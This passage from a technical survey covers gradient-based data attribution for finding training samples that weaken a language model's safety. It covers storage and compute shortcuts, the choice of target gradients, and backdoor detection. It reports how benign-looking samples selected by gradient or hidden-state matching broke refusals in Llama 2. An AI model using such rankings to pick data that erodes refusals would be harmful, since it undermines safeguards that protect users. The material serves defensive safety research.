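With a single fixed target, there is no need to store the sample gradients. The target gradient stays in memory, and each sample's gradient can be discarded once its dot product with the target has been computed, which leaves one number per sample. Trying a second target later requires another pass over the data. Compressed gradients are worth storing because they allow new targets to be tried without recomputing every sample's gradient.

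### LoRA gradients and random projection

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to the layers. For Llama 2 7B, Xia and colleagues report that the LoRA gradient is less than 2% of the model's size. At that size, storing gradients for a million samples would still take up to 280 terabytes. *DATE-LM* estimates that LoRA also saves about a third of the arithmetic, because the backward pass still goes through the frozen layers but no longer computes gradients for their weights. Xia and colleagues use LoRA in all their cost experiments, so the results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using it.

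The second saving is random projection. Xia and colleagues multiply each LoRA gradient $g$ by a fixed matrix $\Pi$ whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, which leaves $d = 8{,}192$ numbers. After division by $\sqrt{d}$, dot products stay the same on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{d}\,(\Pi^\top g)\cdot(\Pi^\top h)\right] = g \cdot h$$

For two gradients of length 1 at nearly right angles, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.011 here and would be 0.031 with $d = 1{,}024$. An error of this size hardly matters for a sample strongly aligned with the target, but it can reverse the sign of a weak conflict.

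Xia and colleagues scored about 270,000 samples at four checkpoints, storing 8,192 numbers per sample at each checkpoint. At two bytes per number, that comes to 17.7 GB, the size they report. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU. After that, selecting data for a target took less than a minute.

They also measured the effect of reducing resource use further. Training on random data gave an average score of 46.0 across their three skill benchmarks, and the default version of LESS gave 49.3.

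| Change to LESS | Average score |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint instead of four | 47.8 |
| No warm-up run (gradients from the original model) | 46.2 |
| Warm-up on 25% of the data instead of 5% | 49.9 |
| Warm-up on all the data | 50.5 |

Using one checkpoint cuts gradient computation and storage to a quarter, but loses almost half of the gain over random selection. Skipping the warm-up loses nearly all of it. That test also had to use the SGD formula, because an untrained run has no Adam averages, but the formula alone lowered performance by only 0.8 points in the earlier comparison, so most of the loss probably comes from the missing warm-up. Safety filters that take their gradients from an off-the-shelf model may have the same problem, although a score that works poorly for finding useful training data might still work for finding unsafe data. Projections smaller than 8,192 numbers, down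 to 1,024, performed worse but still beat random selection.

Projection saves storage but requires extra computation. For a LoRA gradient of 140 million numbers, the matrix $\Pi$ would have more than a trillion entries, so the software generates it piece by piece instead of storing it. When *DATE-LM* compared methods for selecting training data, it left the projection out of LESS because projecting added computation without improving the results.

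### GIST's objection to Adam scores under LoRA

*GIST* (2026) challenges combining LoRA gradients with the Adam correction. Adam's division is done separately for each weight, so scores that use it as a guide to the shape of the loss treat LoRA weights as independent when they are not.

A LoRA layer with one number in each matrix shows why. The layer changes the original weight by the product $ab$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.01$, raising $a$ by 0.1 changes the product by 0.001, while raising $b$ by 0.1 changes it by 0.1. The effect of changing $a$ depends on $b$, and a correction that handles each weight separately cannot represent that. Gradients for $a$ are typically a hundred times smaller than those for $b$. Adam's division brings both to the same size, which also amplifies any noise in the gradient for $a$.

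According to *GIST*, most directions in LoRA's weight space carry little except such noise, so the division amplifies the noise along with the useful part. A dot product partly offsets this, because the target gradient is small in the same entries. The cosine used by LESS offsets it less well, because it also divides by the rescaled gradient's length, which the amplified entries increase. The one-step derivation still holds, since Adam does take the rescaled step. The objection concerns how well the rescaled gradient indicates how much a sample could reduce the loss.

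*GIST* proposes replacing both the rescaling and the random matrix. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the main directions in the target examples' gradients, then projects the training gradients onto those directions and scores them by their alignment with the target. *GIST* reports results as good as or better than the strongest baseline, using 0.29% of the baseline's storage and 25% of its computing time.

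The stored gradients take up little space because the projection discards directions that are absent from the target examples' gradients. If the target gradient lies within the retained directions, the projection does not change its plain dot product with each training gradient. But the stored gradients are only useful for that target and similar ones, so a developer who later wants to test for a different kind of harm would have to compute the training gradients again.

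### Low-rank factors

A further saving comes from the way a layer produces its gradient. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. For each token $t$, the forward pass supplies the input $x_t$ and the backward pass supplies $\delta_t$, the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the whole matrix is

$$\nabla_W \ell = \sum_t \delta_t\, x_t^\top.$$

One can therefore compress $x_t$ and $\delta_t$ before multiplying them, which avoids forming the full gradient. LoGRA, the method that *LoRIF* builds on, does this with two small random matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, reducing the full gradient to 1,024 numbers would require a random matrix with 17 billion entries. Reducing $x_t$ and $\delta_t$ to 32 numbers each also produces 1,024 numbers when they are multiplied, but the two matrices have only 262,144 entries in total.

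The result is still a 32-by-32 matrix for each layer and sample. *LoRIF* approximates this matrix by the product of a column $u$ and a row $v^\top$, which reduces the numbers to store from 1,024 to 64. This is a rank-1 approximation, and summing the products of several such pairs gives a closer one. These approximations work because the gradient matrices of single samples tend to have a few dominant directions.

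*LoRIF* tested the saving on GPT2-small with about 233,000 training sequences. It measured quality as the rank correlation between the behaviour predicted from the scores and the actual behaviour of models retrained on subsets of the data. All the methods in the table except the plain dot product also correct for curvature.

| Method | Storage (GiB) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LoGRA, large projection | 574.9 | 0.312 |
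| LoRIF, larger projection, 32 pairs | 511.0 | 0.343 |
| LoGRA, medium projection | 143.7 | 0.214 |
| LoRIF, larger projection, 1 pair | 16.6 | 0.207 |
| LoGRA, small projection | 35.9 | 0.137 |
| LoRIF, medium projection, 1 pair | 4.1 | 0.139 |
| Plain dot product, large projection | 574.9 | 0.058 |

LoRIF needs about a ninth of the storage that LoGRA needs for equal quality. For a given amount of storage, a larger projection with one pair of vectors does better than a smaller one with several pairs. Smaller files also make queries faster, since LoGRA spent 96% of its 211-second query time loading gradients. LoRIF took 7 seconds with the same projection size. Building the store still requires a gradient pass over all the data.

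The last row of the table shows a much larger loss, with the correlation falling from 0.312 to 0.058 without the curvature correction. On the larger OLMo 3 7B model, retraining on many subsets took too much compute, so *LoRIF* measured how much one extra training step on the top-ranked samples raised the probability of a given answer. The gap was much smaller on this test, where the uncorrected dot product scored 0.411 and LoGRA scored 0.546. The models and data differ, but one would expect this pattern from a score derived from a single step. With the projection size held fixed, the low-rank approximations cut storage from 1,639 to 81 GiB and reduced the OLMo score only from 0.546 to 0.495.

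### SimpleLoRIF, step by step

Reddy and colleagues simplified LoRIF to filter a full fine-tuning dataset for safety. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, treats each sample as follows:

1. Run the sample forward through the whole network, then run the backward pass through the last four transformer blocks only. (A language model is a stack of these blocks, each containing several linear layers.)
2. In each linear layer of those blocks, multiply the inputs and the output gradients by fixed random matrices, which shortens each to 32 numbers per token.
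3. Multiply the shortened vectors and add up the results over the tokens. This gives a 32-by-32 matrix, with 1,024 numbers.
4. Find the best rank-1 approximation $uv^\top$ by a few rounds of repeated multiplication, and store only $u$ and $v$, which together have 64 numbers.

The similarity between a training sample and a target example $z'$ is then a sum over layers:

$$s(z, z') = \sum_\ell \left(u_\ell \cdot u'_\ell\right)\left(v_\ell \cdot v'_\ell\right)$$

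This equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients, and computing it doesn't require rebuilding either matrix. In a Qwen model with seven linear layers per block, four blocks come to 1,792 numbers per sample. At four bytes each, the numbers for all 939,343 samples would take up about 6.7 GB.

SimpleLoRIF has no curvature correction. Curvature can change the order of samples as well as the size of their scores, as the two-weight example in the previous section showed. Reddy and colleagues' reason for omitting the correction, that they use the scores only to rank samples, is therefore not sufficient. A better defence would be that the uncorrected ranking works in practice, which only retraining can establish.

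To reduce computation, they varied the projection size, the number of blocks, the number of tokens read and the size of the scoring model. The projection size made little difference to speed or quality. Reading fewer tokens worked, but they judged it risky for longer documents, and using a smaller scoring model reduced quality too much. Limiting the number of blocks gave the best trade-off between speed and quality. Four blocks reached an AUC of 0.684 with a 91.53% speedup over the version without this limit. Two blocks reached only 0.65, and six or eight added little.

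The 91.53% speedup could mean 91.53% less time, which is about twelve times as fast, or 91.53% more samples per hour, which is about twice as fast. In a network of 28 blocks, limiting the backward pass to four blocks saves about 57% of the arithmetic, which would make scoring a little over twice as fast. To be twelve times as fast, scoring would also have to gain a lot from larger batches, which the lower memory use did allow.

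The AUC also has limited relevance to safety. It measures how well the score predicted which mathematics benchmark questions a model would newly answer correctly after training, not how well it ranked training samples by harmfulness. The ablation therefore supports four blocks as a reasonable compromise for tracing mathematical skill, but using them for safety data assumes that the same layers matter.

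With these settings, Reddy and colleagues used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to score all 939,343 samples in 1 hour and 1 minute on eight H100 GPUs. They then used the scores to build the filtered dataset SafeTulu.

### Which layers to keep

SimpleLoRIF uses the last blocks because their gradients take little compute to obtain, but these blocks may not be the most informative. Earlier work by Yeh and colleagues recommended the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors at the start of the network. They argued that if many samples have large gradients for a weight but those gradients largely cancel, training barely moves the weight, yet the weight still adds a large amount to every score.

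Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested this advice in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They used four models, from RoBERTa-Large to Mistral 7B, on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, with noise added to the training data. For each group of layers, they removed the 30% of samples with the worst scores, retrained, and measured task accuracy, repeating this with ten random seeds. Middle attention layers gave better scores than the embedding layer, and the amount of cancellation in a layer did not reliably predict how useful that layer was.

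How one combines scores across layers also matters. In a plain average or sum, a layer with large gradients can dominate the result, and opposite scores cancel. Vitel and Chhabra tried ranking the training samples separately for each layer and target example, then adding up the ranks. In another version, they gave votes only to the lowest-ranked samples for each layer and target example. Both methods often beat averaging. SimpleLoRIF sums over layers, so it could have the same problems.

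Neither result settles which layers to use for safety data, since corrupted classification data differs from harmless-looking conversations that weaken refusals, but the evidence makes the middle layers worth testing. In a 28-block network, computing gradients for four middle blocks takes about a third more arithmetic than for the last four, because the backward pass must first go through the blocks above. The total would still be over 40% below that of a full gradient. Reddy and colleagues varied the number of top blocks in their ablation but did not try middle blocks.

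### Smaller models as scorers

All the resource requirements described so far grow with the size of the model that computes the gradients, so scoring samples with a smaller model reduces them all. This assumes that two samples with similar gradients in the small model also have similar gradients in the large one.

Using one model to select training data for another has worked well for ordinary skills. Xia and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to select data for two other models. Llama 2 13B averaged 54.0 on the three benchmarks when trained on that data, compared with 53.1 when trained on data selected using its own gradients. Mistral 7B averaged about 59.4 in both cases. Even a Pythia model with 14 million weights, which could not do the tasks itself, selected data that helped much larger Pythia models.

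The evidence is less reassuring for safety. Reddy and colleagues used a 0.6-billion-weight scorer for their large run, even though shrinking the scorer had reduced quality too much in their mathematics test. They also tried to tell insecure from secure code with Qwen2.5-Coder models of different sizes, none fine-tuned on the insecure code. The AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. All these values are close to chance, so they are weak evidence about which size is best, but the smallest scorer barely distinguished the two kinds of code. Retraining experiments are needed to test how well one model's scores carry over to training another.

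One can also shrink the target model itself instead of picking a smaller model from the same family. The usual method, SVD compression, replaces each weight matrix $W$ with its closest low-rank approximation $\widehat W$. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, found this method poorly suited to ranking samples by influence. In a small four-layer network, moderate compression barely changed the loss, but the ranking deteriorated much faster than the loss did.

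Their method, IProX, chooses $\widehat W$ by a different criterion. If compression changes a layer by $E = \widehat W - W$, the loss on a sample changes to first order by

$$e(z) = \delta(z)^\top E\, h(z),$$

where $h$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to its output. IProX makes the average of $e(z)^2$ as small as possible. An error in $W$ therefore counts for more where inputs are typically large and where the loss is sensitive to the output. Chen and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about smoothness and about how far the training and target data differ, this average limits the change in influence scores. A second stage trains the compressed model to match the original's gradients and output probabilities.

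With Qwen3-4B as the target model, a 1.5-billion-weight proxy made this way selected better training data than the standard Qwen3-1.7B. For Llama 3.2 3B, IProX beat the other proxies with less than half the computation needed to use the full model. These tests also measured general performance. Building a proxy takes extra work for each target model, so it makes most sense for a large dataset or repeated use.

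### From gradients to projections of activations

The most drastic way to reduce computation is to skip the backward pass. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows how a gradient score turns into a simple operation on activations, the numbers a layer produces while the model reads a text. The target is a direction $v$ in one layer's activations, chosen to represent a trait such as "evil". The strength of the trait on a test input $x_T$ is $f_v = v \cdot a(x_T)$, where $a$ is the vector of that layer's activations.

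The starting point is an influence function with $f_v$ in place of the target loss. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means that training on $z$ strengthens the trait, it is

$$-\,\nabla_\theta f_v(x_T)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z).$$

The first approximation replaces the Hessian $H$ with the identity matrix, which gives a one-step score. By the chain rule, each gradient then splits into two factors. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the activations change with the weights, written $J_T$ for the test input and $J_z$ for the training sample. The score becomes

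$$-\,v^\top J_T J_z^\top\, \nabla_a \ell(z).$$

The middle part, $J_T J_z^\top$, describes how a change learned on the training sample carries over to the test input. The second approximation replaces this with the identity matrix too:

$$-\,v \cdot \nabla_a \ell(z)$$

This assumes that any shift in activations implied by the sample will appear unchanged on the test input. The formula no longer includes the test input, so it doesn't depend on how similar the two prompts are.

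This leaves a gradient with respect to the activations, which points away from the training answer. Kowal and colleagues approximate its negative by taking the activations for the training answer $y$ and subtracting those for the model's own answer $y'$ to the same prompt $x$. This gives the projection difference, $v \cdot [a(x,y) - a(x,y')]$, a score from earlier work on such trait directions. Dropping the term for the model's own answer gives the vector filter, $v \cdot a(x,y)$. The vector filter takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate an answer, but it can flag text that the model would have produced anyway and would learn little from.

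On 1,000 training samples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence without any of these approximations took 1,170. Projection difference took 142 seconds, and the vector filter took 57, about a twentieth as long as influence functions. In filtering experiments, these two faster scores often performed almost as well as influence functions.

The factor of twenty overstates how much avoiding gradients saves, because the slow methods also estimate curvature. *DATE-LM* gives a fairer comparison. It scored 200,000 samples with an eight-billion-weight Llama model and no curvature correction. Comparing activations took about 4 hours on one GPU, and comparing gradients took about 9. The ratio is close to the factor of two expected from the operation counts under LoRA.

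### Runtimes compared

*DATE-LM* also timed five gradient methods on the same task, which is to find the unsafe samples (fewer than 100) among about 10,000 ordinary conversations. The table gives running times in hours on one A6000 GPU. EK-FAC and DataInf both approximate the inverse Hessian.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8 |
| Cosine | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8 |
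| LESS (one checkpoint) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| DataInf | 1 | 10 | too costly |
| EK-FAC | 4 | 12 | too costly |

Using curvature adds the most computing time. On the two small models, EK-FAC took eight to ten times as long as a dot product, and neither curvature method was practical on the largest model. LESS took about an hour longer than the cosine on every model, so its relative overhead shrinks as models grow. A single scoring pass on the 8B model took 8 hours, while each training pass on the same data took about 5, which fits the rule that scoring takes at least as long as training.

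At that rate, scoring the 939,343 samples that Reddy and colleagues filtered would take about 740 GPU-hours with plain dot products from the 8B model. SimpleLoRIF took about eight. Its scorer was 13 times smaller, which would reduce the time to about 56 GPU-hours if time is proportional to model size. The remaining factor of seven covers the shortened backward pass, larger batches, faster GPUs and any difference in text length. The largest saving therefore probably came from the smaller scorer, the only shortcut that had reduced quality too much in their own ablation.

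## Ablation studies: how the choice of target changes the ranking

The accuracy of an alignment score depends on how well the target gradient represents the behaviour. A behaviour such as refusing harmful requests cannot be differentiated directly, so every target gradient comes from a substitute, such as the loss on ten unsafe answers. If the substitute and the behaviour change in different ways, even a perfectly computed score will rank the samples incorrectly.

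Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated this problem from approximation error in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* by using an image classifier simple enough for them to compute the effect of a training step exactly. For the same test images and steps, they ranked training samples by their effect on four quantities: the loss, the logit of the correct class (the model's raw output before conversion to a probability), and a soft and a hard version of the margin by which that class leads. The loss and the soft margin gave identical rankings because each is a monotonic function of the other. The logit and the hard margin gave significantly different ones.

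### Types of target

Let $\varphi$ be a differentiable quantity that falls as the unwanted behaviour becomes more likely. The target gradient is then $\nabla\varphi$, and $g_z \cdot \nabla\varphi$ is a suspicion score, since a positive value means that training on $z$ should lower $\varphi$. These are the main choices:

| Target | $\varphi$ |
|---|---|
| Example answers | $\ell(x, y_{\text{harm}})$, averaged over the examples |
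| Harmful and safe anchors | $\ell(x, y_{\text{harm}}) - \ell(x, y_{\text{safe}})$, averaged likewise |
| Opening tokens | Either of the above, with the loss on the first $k$ tokens only |
| Gap between two logits | $\text{logit}_{\text{refuse}}(x) - \text{logit}_{\text{comply}}(x)$ |
| Judged outputs | $-\frac{1}{k}\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)\,\log p(y_j \mid x)$ |
| Concept direction | $-\,v \cdot a(x)$ |

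Here $x$ is a request and $y$ is an answer. In the fourth row, the logits are for a word that typically opens a refusal and one that typically opens a compliant answer. In the fifth row, $y_j$ is one of $k$ answers sampled from the model, $r_j$ is a judge's rating of how bad it is, and $\bar r$ is the average rating. In the last row, $a$ and $v$ are a layer's activations and a trait direction, as before.

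Example answers are the simplest target. Xia and colleagues used them to select data for ordinary skills. In their test on insecure code, Reddy and colleagues scored each sample by its mean similarity to a set of unsafe answers. Because the dot product is linear, a sample's mean similarity to many examples equals its similarity to their mean gradient, so a varied target set reduces to a single vector.

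That can hide a conflict. If two unsafe answers have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and a sample with gradient (1, −1) scores zero even though training on it makes the first answer more likely. One remedy is to group the target gradients into clusters and score each sample by its closest match among the cluster centres $\mu_c$:

$$\text{score}(z) = \max_c\; g_z \cdot \mu_c$$

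In the example, the sample would score 1 if each answer had its own cluster. But taking the highest of several scores also favours chance matches, and automatic clustering might group answers by layout instead of by kind of harm.

### He and colleagues' experiment with two anchors

A 2024 experiment shows most clearly that the choice of target can ruin a ranking. To find harmless-looking samples that break refusals, He and colleagues took candidates from Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and first used keywords to remove openly malicious prompts and safety examples.

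Their harmful anchor was the average gradient of ten requests about illegal activities, each with an answer that complied. Their safe anchor used the same requests with refusals. They computed the gradients on Llama 2 7B Chat from the first ten tokens of each answer, and compared two scores:

$$\text{one-sided: } g_z \cdot g_{\text{harm}} \qquad\qquad \text{two-sided: } g_z \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g_z \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

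For each score, they fine-tuned the model for five passes on the 100 top-ranked samples and, separately, on the 100 bottom-ranked ones. They then gave each resulting model 520 harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-3.5 gave the worst mark on a five-point scale. The original model's attack success rate was 0%. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the rates after fine-tuning, in per cent, over five runs.

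| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random samples | 13.0 ± 8.6 | 8.2 ± 5.0 |
| Harmful anchor only, top 100 | 46.6 ± 17.2 | 4.9 ± 1.2 |
| Harmful anchor only, bottom 100 | 53.1 ± 10.5 | 47.9 ± 16.1 |
| Both anchors, top 100 | 66.5 ± 5.5 | 53.3 ± 17.4 |
| Both anchors, bottom 100 | 3.8 ± 1.3 | 17.5 ± 12.0 |

The ranking failed when it used only the harmful anchor. On Alpaca, the highest- and lowest-scoring samples both did far more damage than random samples, and the difference between the two groups was smaller than the spread across runs. On Dolly, the order was reversed. The highest-scoring samples did no more damage than random ones, while fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring samples produced a model that complied with almost half of the harmful requests.

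Adding the safe anchor put both datasets in the right order. The top-ranked Alpaca samples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful samples, which gave 65.8%. The result is weaker at the bottom of the Dolly ranking, where 17.5% is no better than random selection. On that dataset, the score could find dangerous samples but not especially safe ones.

He and colleagues also ranked GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Attack success was 53.4% after training on the top 100 samples, 41.0% after random ones and 19.4% after the bottom 100, while accuracy on mathematics questions stayed between 19% and 21%. The top Alpaca samples, chosen with the 7B model, also damaged other models more than random samples did. Attack success was 61.8% against 28.8% for random samples on Llama 2 13B, 43.3% against 25.9% on Llama 3 8B, and 48.8% against 34.2% on Google's Gemma 7B.

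The details of the anchors mattered a good deal. When the anchors were requests about hate speech instead of illegal activities, the top samples gave 40.2% and the bottom ones 11.1%. In a separate ablation on the number of examples and tokens, the default settings gave 54.8% for the top samples. Using the first five tokens of each answer lowered this to 44.8%, and using five harmful examples instead of ten lowered it to 17.1%, hardly more than random selection. These results suggest that ten examples is close to the minimum, though He and colleagues regard ten as enough.

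He and colleagues obtained the paper's best-known result, an attack success rate of over 70% after training on 100 benign samples, by matching hidden states (the activations at the last token of each answer), not gradients. The exact figure was 71.0%, on Alpaca. Later papers do not always make this distinction. Reddy and colleagues, for example, credit the figure to samples chosen by gradient, although *DataShield* (2026) describes the two-sided gradient score correctly.

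Hidden states were less reliable on the other datasets. On Dolly, samples selected using hidden states gave 31.8%, compared with 53.3% for those selected using gradients. On GSM8K, the hidden-state ranking was reversed, with 18.3% for the top samples and 47.3% for the bottom ones. He et al. used only a harmful anchor with hidden states, so this may be the same failure as in the one-sided gradient rankings.

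The experiment is best read as showing what is wrong with one-sided targets. It does not show that gradient conflict is the main reason benign fine-tuning weakens refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later found comparable damage from random samples and from samples at both ends of a gradient ranking.

### Why subtracting a safe anchor helps

He et al. attributed the failure of the one-sided score to unidentified confounding factors. These are plausibly the features that a harmful answer shares with harmless text. The answer's gradient reflects its topic, format and length as well as its compliance, and a match on any of these raises a one-sided score. A refusal of the same request shares some of those features, so subtracting its gradient cancels their contribution.

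There is good evidence that format can dominate a gradient. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and JSON (a structured data format). They compared gradients across eight models and corrected the cosines for noise. The cosine was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same type of format, but about zero when the same benchmark was in different types of format. These formats differ more sharply than ordinary chat answers do, so the effect may be weaker in safety data.

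To illustrate the cancellation, suppose gradients have three components: one for complying instead of refusing, one for topic and one for format. The harmful answer has the gradient (1, 2, 3) and the refusal has (−1, 2, 3).

| Training sample | Gradient | Harmful anchor only | Both anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: weakens refusals, has a different format | (2, 0, −1) | −1 | +4 |
| B: has the same format, no effect on refusals | (0, 0, 2) | +6 | 0 |
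| C: strengthens refusals, has a similar topic and format | (−1, 1, 1) | +4 | −2 |

The one-sided score ranks A, the only dangerous sample, last, much as happened on Dolly. Subtracting the refusal's gradient leaves (2, 0, 0), which depends only on compliance, and A then ranks first.

However, subtraction cancels only what the two answers share. If the harmful answer is a numbered list and the refusal is a plain sentence, the refusal's gradient might be (−1, 2, 0), which makes the difference (2, 0, 3). B, the harmless list, scores 6 and is again at the top. A and C both score 1, so the ranking no longer separates the dangerous sample from the protective one.

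Something similar probably happened in the real experiment, where 45 of the top 100 Alpaca samples asked for a list. But there the list format itself was harmful. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers of 100 random samples as lists, the attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that such samples may teach a model to open with "1." instead of an apology. So, unlike in the example, format and compliance are not separate components in a real network, and cancelling format completely could remove part of the signal.

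Simple text features also explain much of why the score selected the samples it did. Choosing 100 Alpaca samples by keywords typical of math questions gave 56.3%, not far below the 66.5% from choosing by gradients. Choosing lists by keyword gave 39.4%.

The improvement may come from the direct information the safe anchor adds about which samples push against refusals, as well as from cancelling shared features. The comparison cannot separate these two effects because it has no ranking based on the safe anchor alone. Refusals to the same requests are still the natural choice for a safe anchor because they match the harmful answers in topic, and it would make sense to match length and layout as well.

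### The same subtraction in other targets

The gap between two logits looks like a different kind of target, but it is a two-sided anchor with answers one token long. The loss on a single token is the logarithm of a normalising sum minus that token's logit. The sum is the same for every possible token, so it disappears when one loss is subtracted from another:

$$\ell(x, \text{"Sure"}) - \ell(x, \text{"I"}) = \text{logit}_{\text{I}}(x) - \text{logit}_{\text{Sure}}(x)$$

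The right-hand side is the safety score that Hu and colleagues used in *GradShield*, where "I" is the typical opening of a refusal. For one-token answers, its gradient is $g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}}$. Their method is therefore the two-sided score with one prompt and one token per answer, except for normalisation and the optimizer's processing of the sample gradient.

Hu and colleagues tested whether one prompt is enough by scoring 500 training samples with each of ten harmful prompts. The scores from one prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with the average scores from the other nine. The samples came in equal numbers from two benign and three harmful datasets, so large differences between datasets may account for much of this agreement. The correlation is weaker evidence that two prompts would agree on the order of samples within one benign dataset, where ranking is harder.

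Targets built from judged outputs go a step further by using the model's own answers. A judge's rating is not differentiable, but the expected rating is, by a standard identity from reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

One can estimate the right-hand side by sampling answers, rating them and weighting each answer's gradient by its rating. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this for emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using ten answers per question. They first subtracted each question's average rating from the ratings of its answers, so that aligned and misaligned answers contribute with opposite signs and features common to all the answers, such as being written in English, cancel. With one bad answer and one good one, this is the two-anchor target, up to a constant factor.

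For answers sampled from the model itself, $\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$ averages to zero over many samples, so shared features would eventually cancel anyway, and subtracting the mean mainly reduces noise. But if someone else wrote the answers, they may share a feature that the model's own answers lack, and averaging over more examples does not remove that feature from the target gradient.

*GradAlign* (2026) uses the same construction to choose problems for reinforcement learning, with correct and incorrect attempts at validation problems in place of good and bad answers. It samples more attempts per validation problem than per training candidate. This makes sense because an error in the target gradient affects every candidate's score, rather than just one as an error in a candidate's gradient would.

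The main limitation is that the model must sometimes misbehave. If it refuses every request, all the ratings are equal, so the weights are zero and there is no target gradient. Paulo and colleagues sampled from a model that was already misaligned. A developer who wants to filter data before any fine-tuning would need to do a trial run first or use written examples instead.

### Concept directions

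Kowal and colleagues argue that scores based on a single test answer favour training samples that resemble it on the surface, so they use concept directions as targets. In one case, the answer recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The most influential groups of training data concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences when the target was the loss on that answer, but oppression, conspiracy theories and crime when the target was an "evil" direction.

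Changing the target also changed much of the ranking beyond that one example. Kowal and colleagues used the same influence-function method for both targets, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of their four datasets.

The direction still has to come from examples. *DataShield*, which compares activations instead of gradients, derives a compliance direction from pairs of compliant and refusing answers. Choosing these pairs raises the same questions as choosing anchors, because any difference in length or layout can end up in the direction.

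### Matching the target to the fault

Li and colleagues tested how much the target matters by changing it while keeping the data and attribution methods fixed. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions whose answers contain a choice and an explanation. Some training samples had the wrong choice, and others had an explanation from a different question.

Detection was measured by average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of bad samples in the data. For wrong choices, targets based on the answer token's logit, or on its margin over the best alternative, scored 0.64 to 0.94, while the loss on the explanation scored only 0.11 to 0.13. For mismatched explanations, the explanation loss was the better target. A one-step gradient score reached 0.596 with the explanation loss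 and 0.242 with the answer margin.

A second experiment used a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a trigger appears. The poisoned samples taught the model to choose a wrong answer when the trigger appeared in a particular context. Other samples contained the same trigger in different contexts and had correct answers. The table shows the average precision for finding the poisoned samples. Random ranking scored 0.105.

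| Target | One-step gradient score | TracIn | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the whole response | 0.092 | 0.481 | 0.091 |
| Loss on the explanation | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.088 |
| Logit of the answer token | 0.221 | 0.872 | 0.183 |
| Margin of the answer token | 0.180 | 0.782 | 0.207 |

TracIn's ranking ranged from chance to very good depending on the target. Removing the 10% of samples with the highest TracIn scores under the answer-logit target and then retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. The other two methods scored only about 0.2 even with their best targets.

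The best target also depends on the method. In a test with mislabelled photos, replacing the loss with the logit as the target raised TracIn's average precision from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered an influence-function method's from 0.535 to 0.421. Li and colleagues conclude that one should choose the target and the method together.

The best targets tested require knowing which token is wrong. A safety problem usually has many unacceptable answers and no single token that separates them from acceptable ones, so a developer has to use a less precise target.

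### A lower loss is not a change in behaviour

He and colleagues acknowledge that lowering the loss on harmful answers may not be the same as raising the attack success rate. The same difficulty appears wherever the outcome is not differentiable. *RoboDrop* (2026), which selects training data for robots, uses the loss on clean demonstrations because one cannot differentiate task success. *Don't stop me now* (2026) warns that choosing among saved versions of a model by loss can miss the most accurate one.

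One reason for the gap is that loss depends on the logarithm of a probability, while behaviour depends on the probability itself. Suppose the probability that a model opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" is 0.0001. If training raises this to 0.001, the loss on that token falls by 2.3, but the model still almost never complies. Raising the probability from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers the loss by only 0.2, but if refusal is the only alternative, the model's most likely response changes from refusing to complying. A one-step score would give the first change more than ten times as much weight as the second.

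The gap between two logits has the same weakness, since it is a difference of two log-probabilities. The judge's expected rating doesn't have this weakness, but it barely changes while compliance is very rare, so it is hard to estimate. Log-probabilities are useful on a safe model because they can reveal movement towards compliance before any harmful answer appears.

Another reason is that the loss adds up over every token in a long answer. The loss on the fiftieth token measures how well the model continues an answer whose first 49 tokens are already in place, but a model that refuses at the first token never reaches that point. If training lowers the loss on each of the 99 tokens after the first by 0.02, the total falls by about 2, even though the model may refuse as reliably as before. A sample could therefore get a high suspicion score just by teaching the model to write clear instructions.

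Restricting the loss to the opening tokens reduces this problem and prevents neutral tokens in a long answer from diluting the signal. But a model can open with a polite refusal and then comply, or open with "Sure" and give harmless advice. A target based on the opening would give the wrong result in both cases.

Developers can check a proxy before using it to rank samples. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on harmful samples and recorded the logit gap and the attack success rate during training. The gap began to fall at about the point where attack success began to rise. This supports the proxy for openly harmful data, where both quantities change a great deal. The changes are much smaller for benign-looking samples, so detecting them would take many more test requests.

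## Detection experiments with known bad samples

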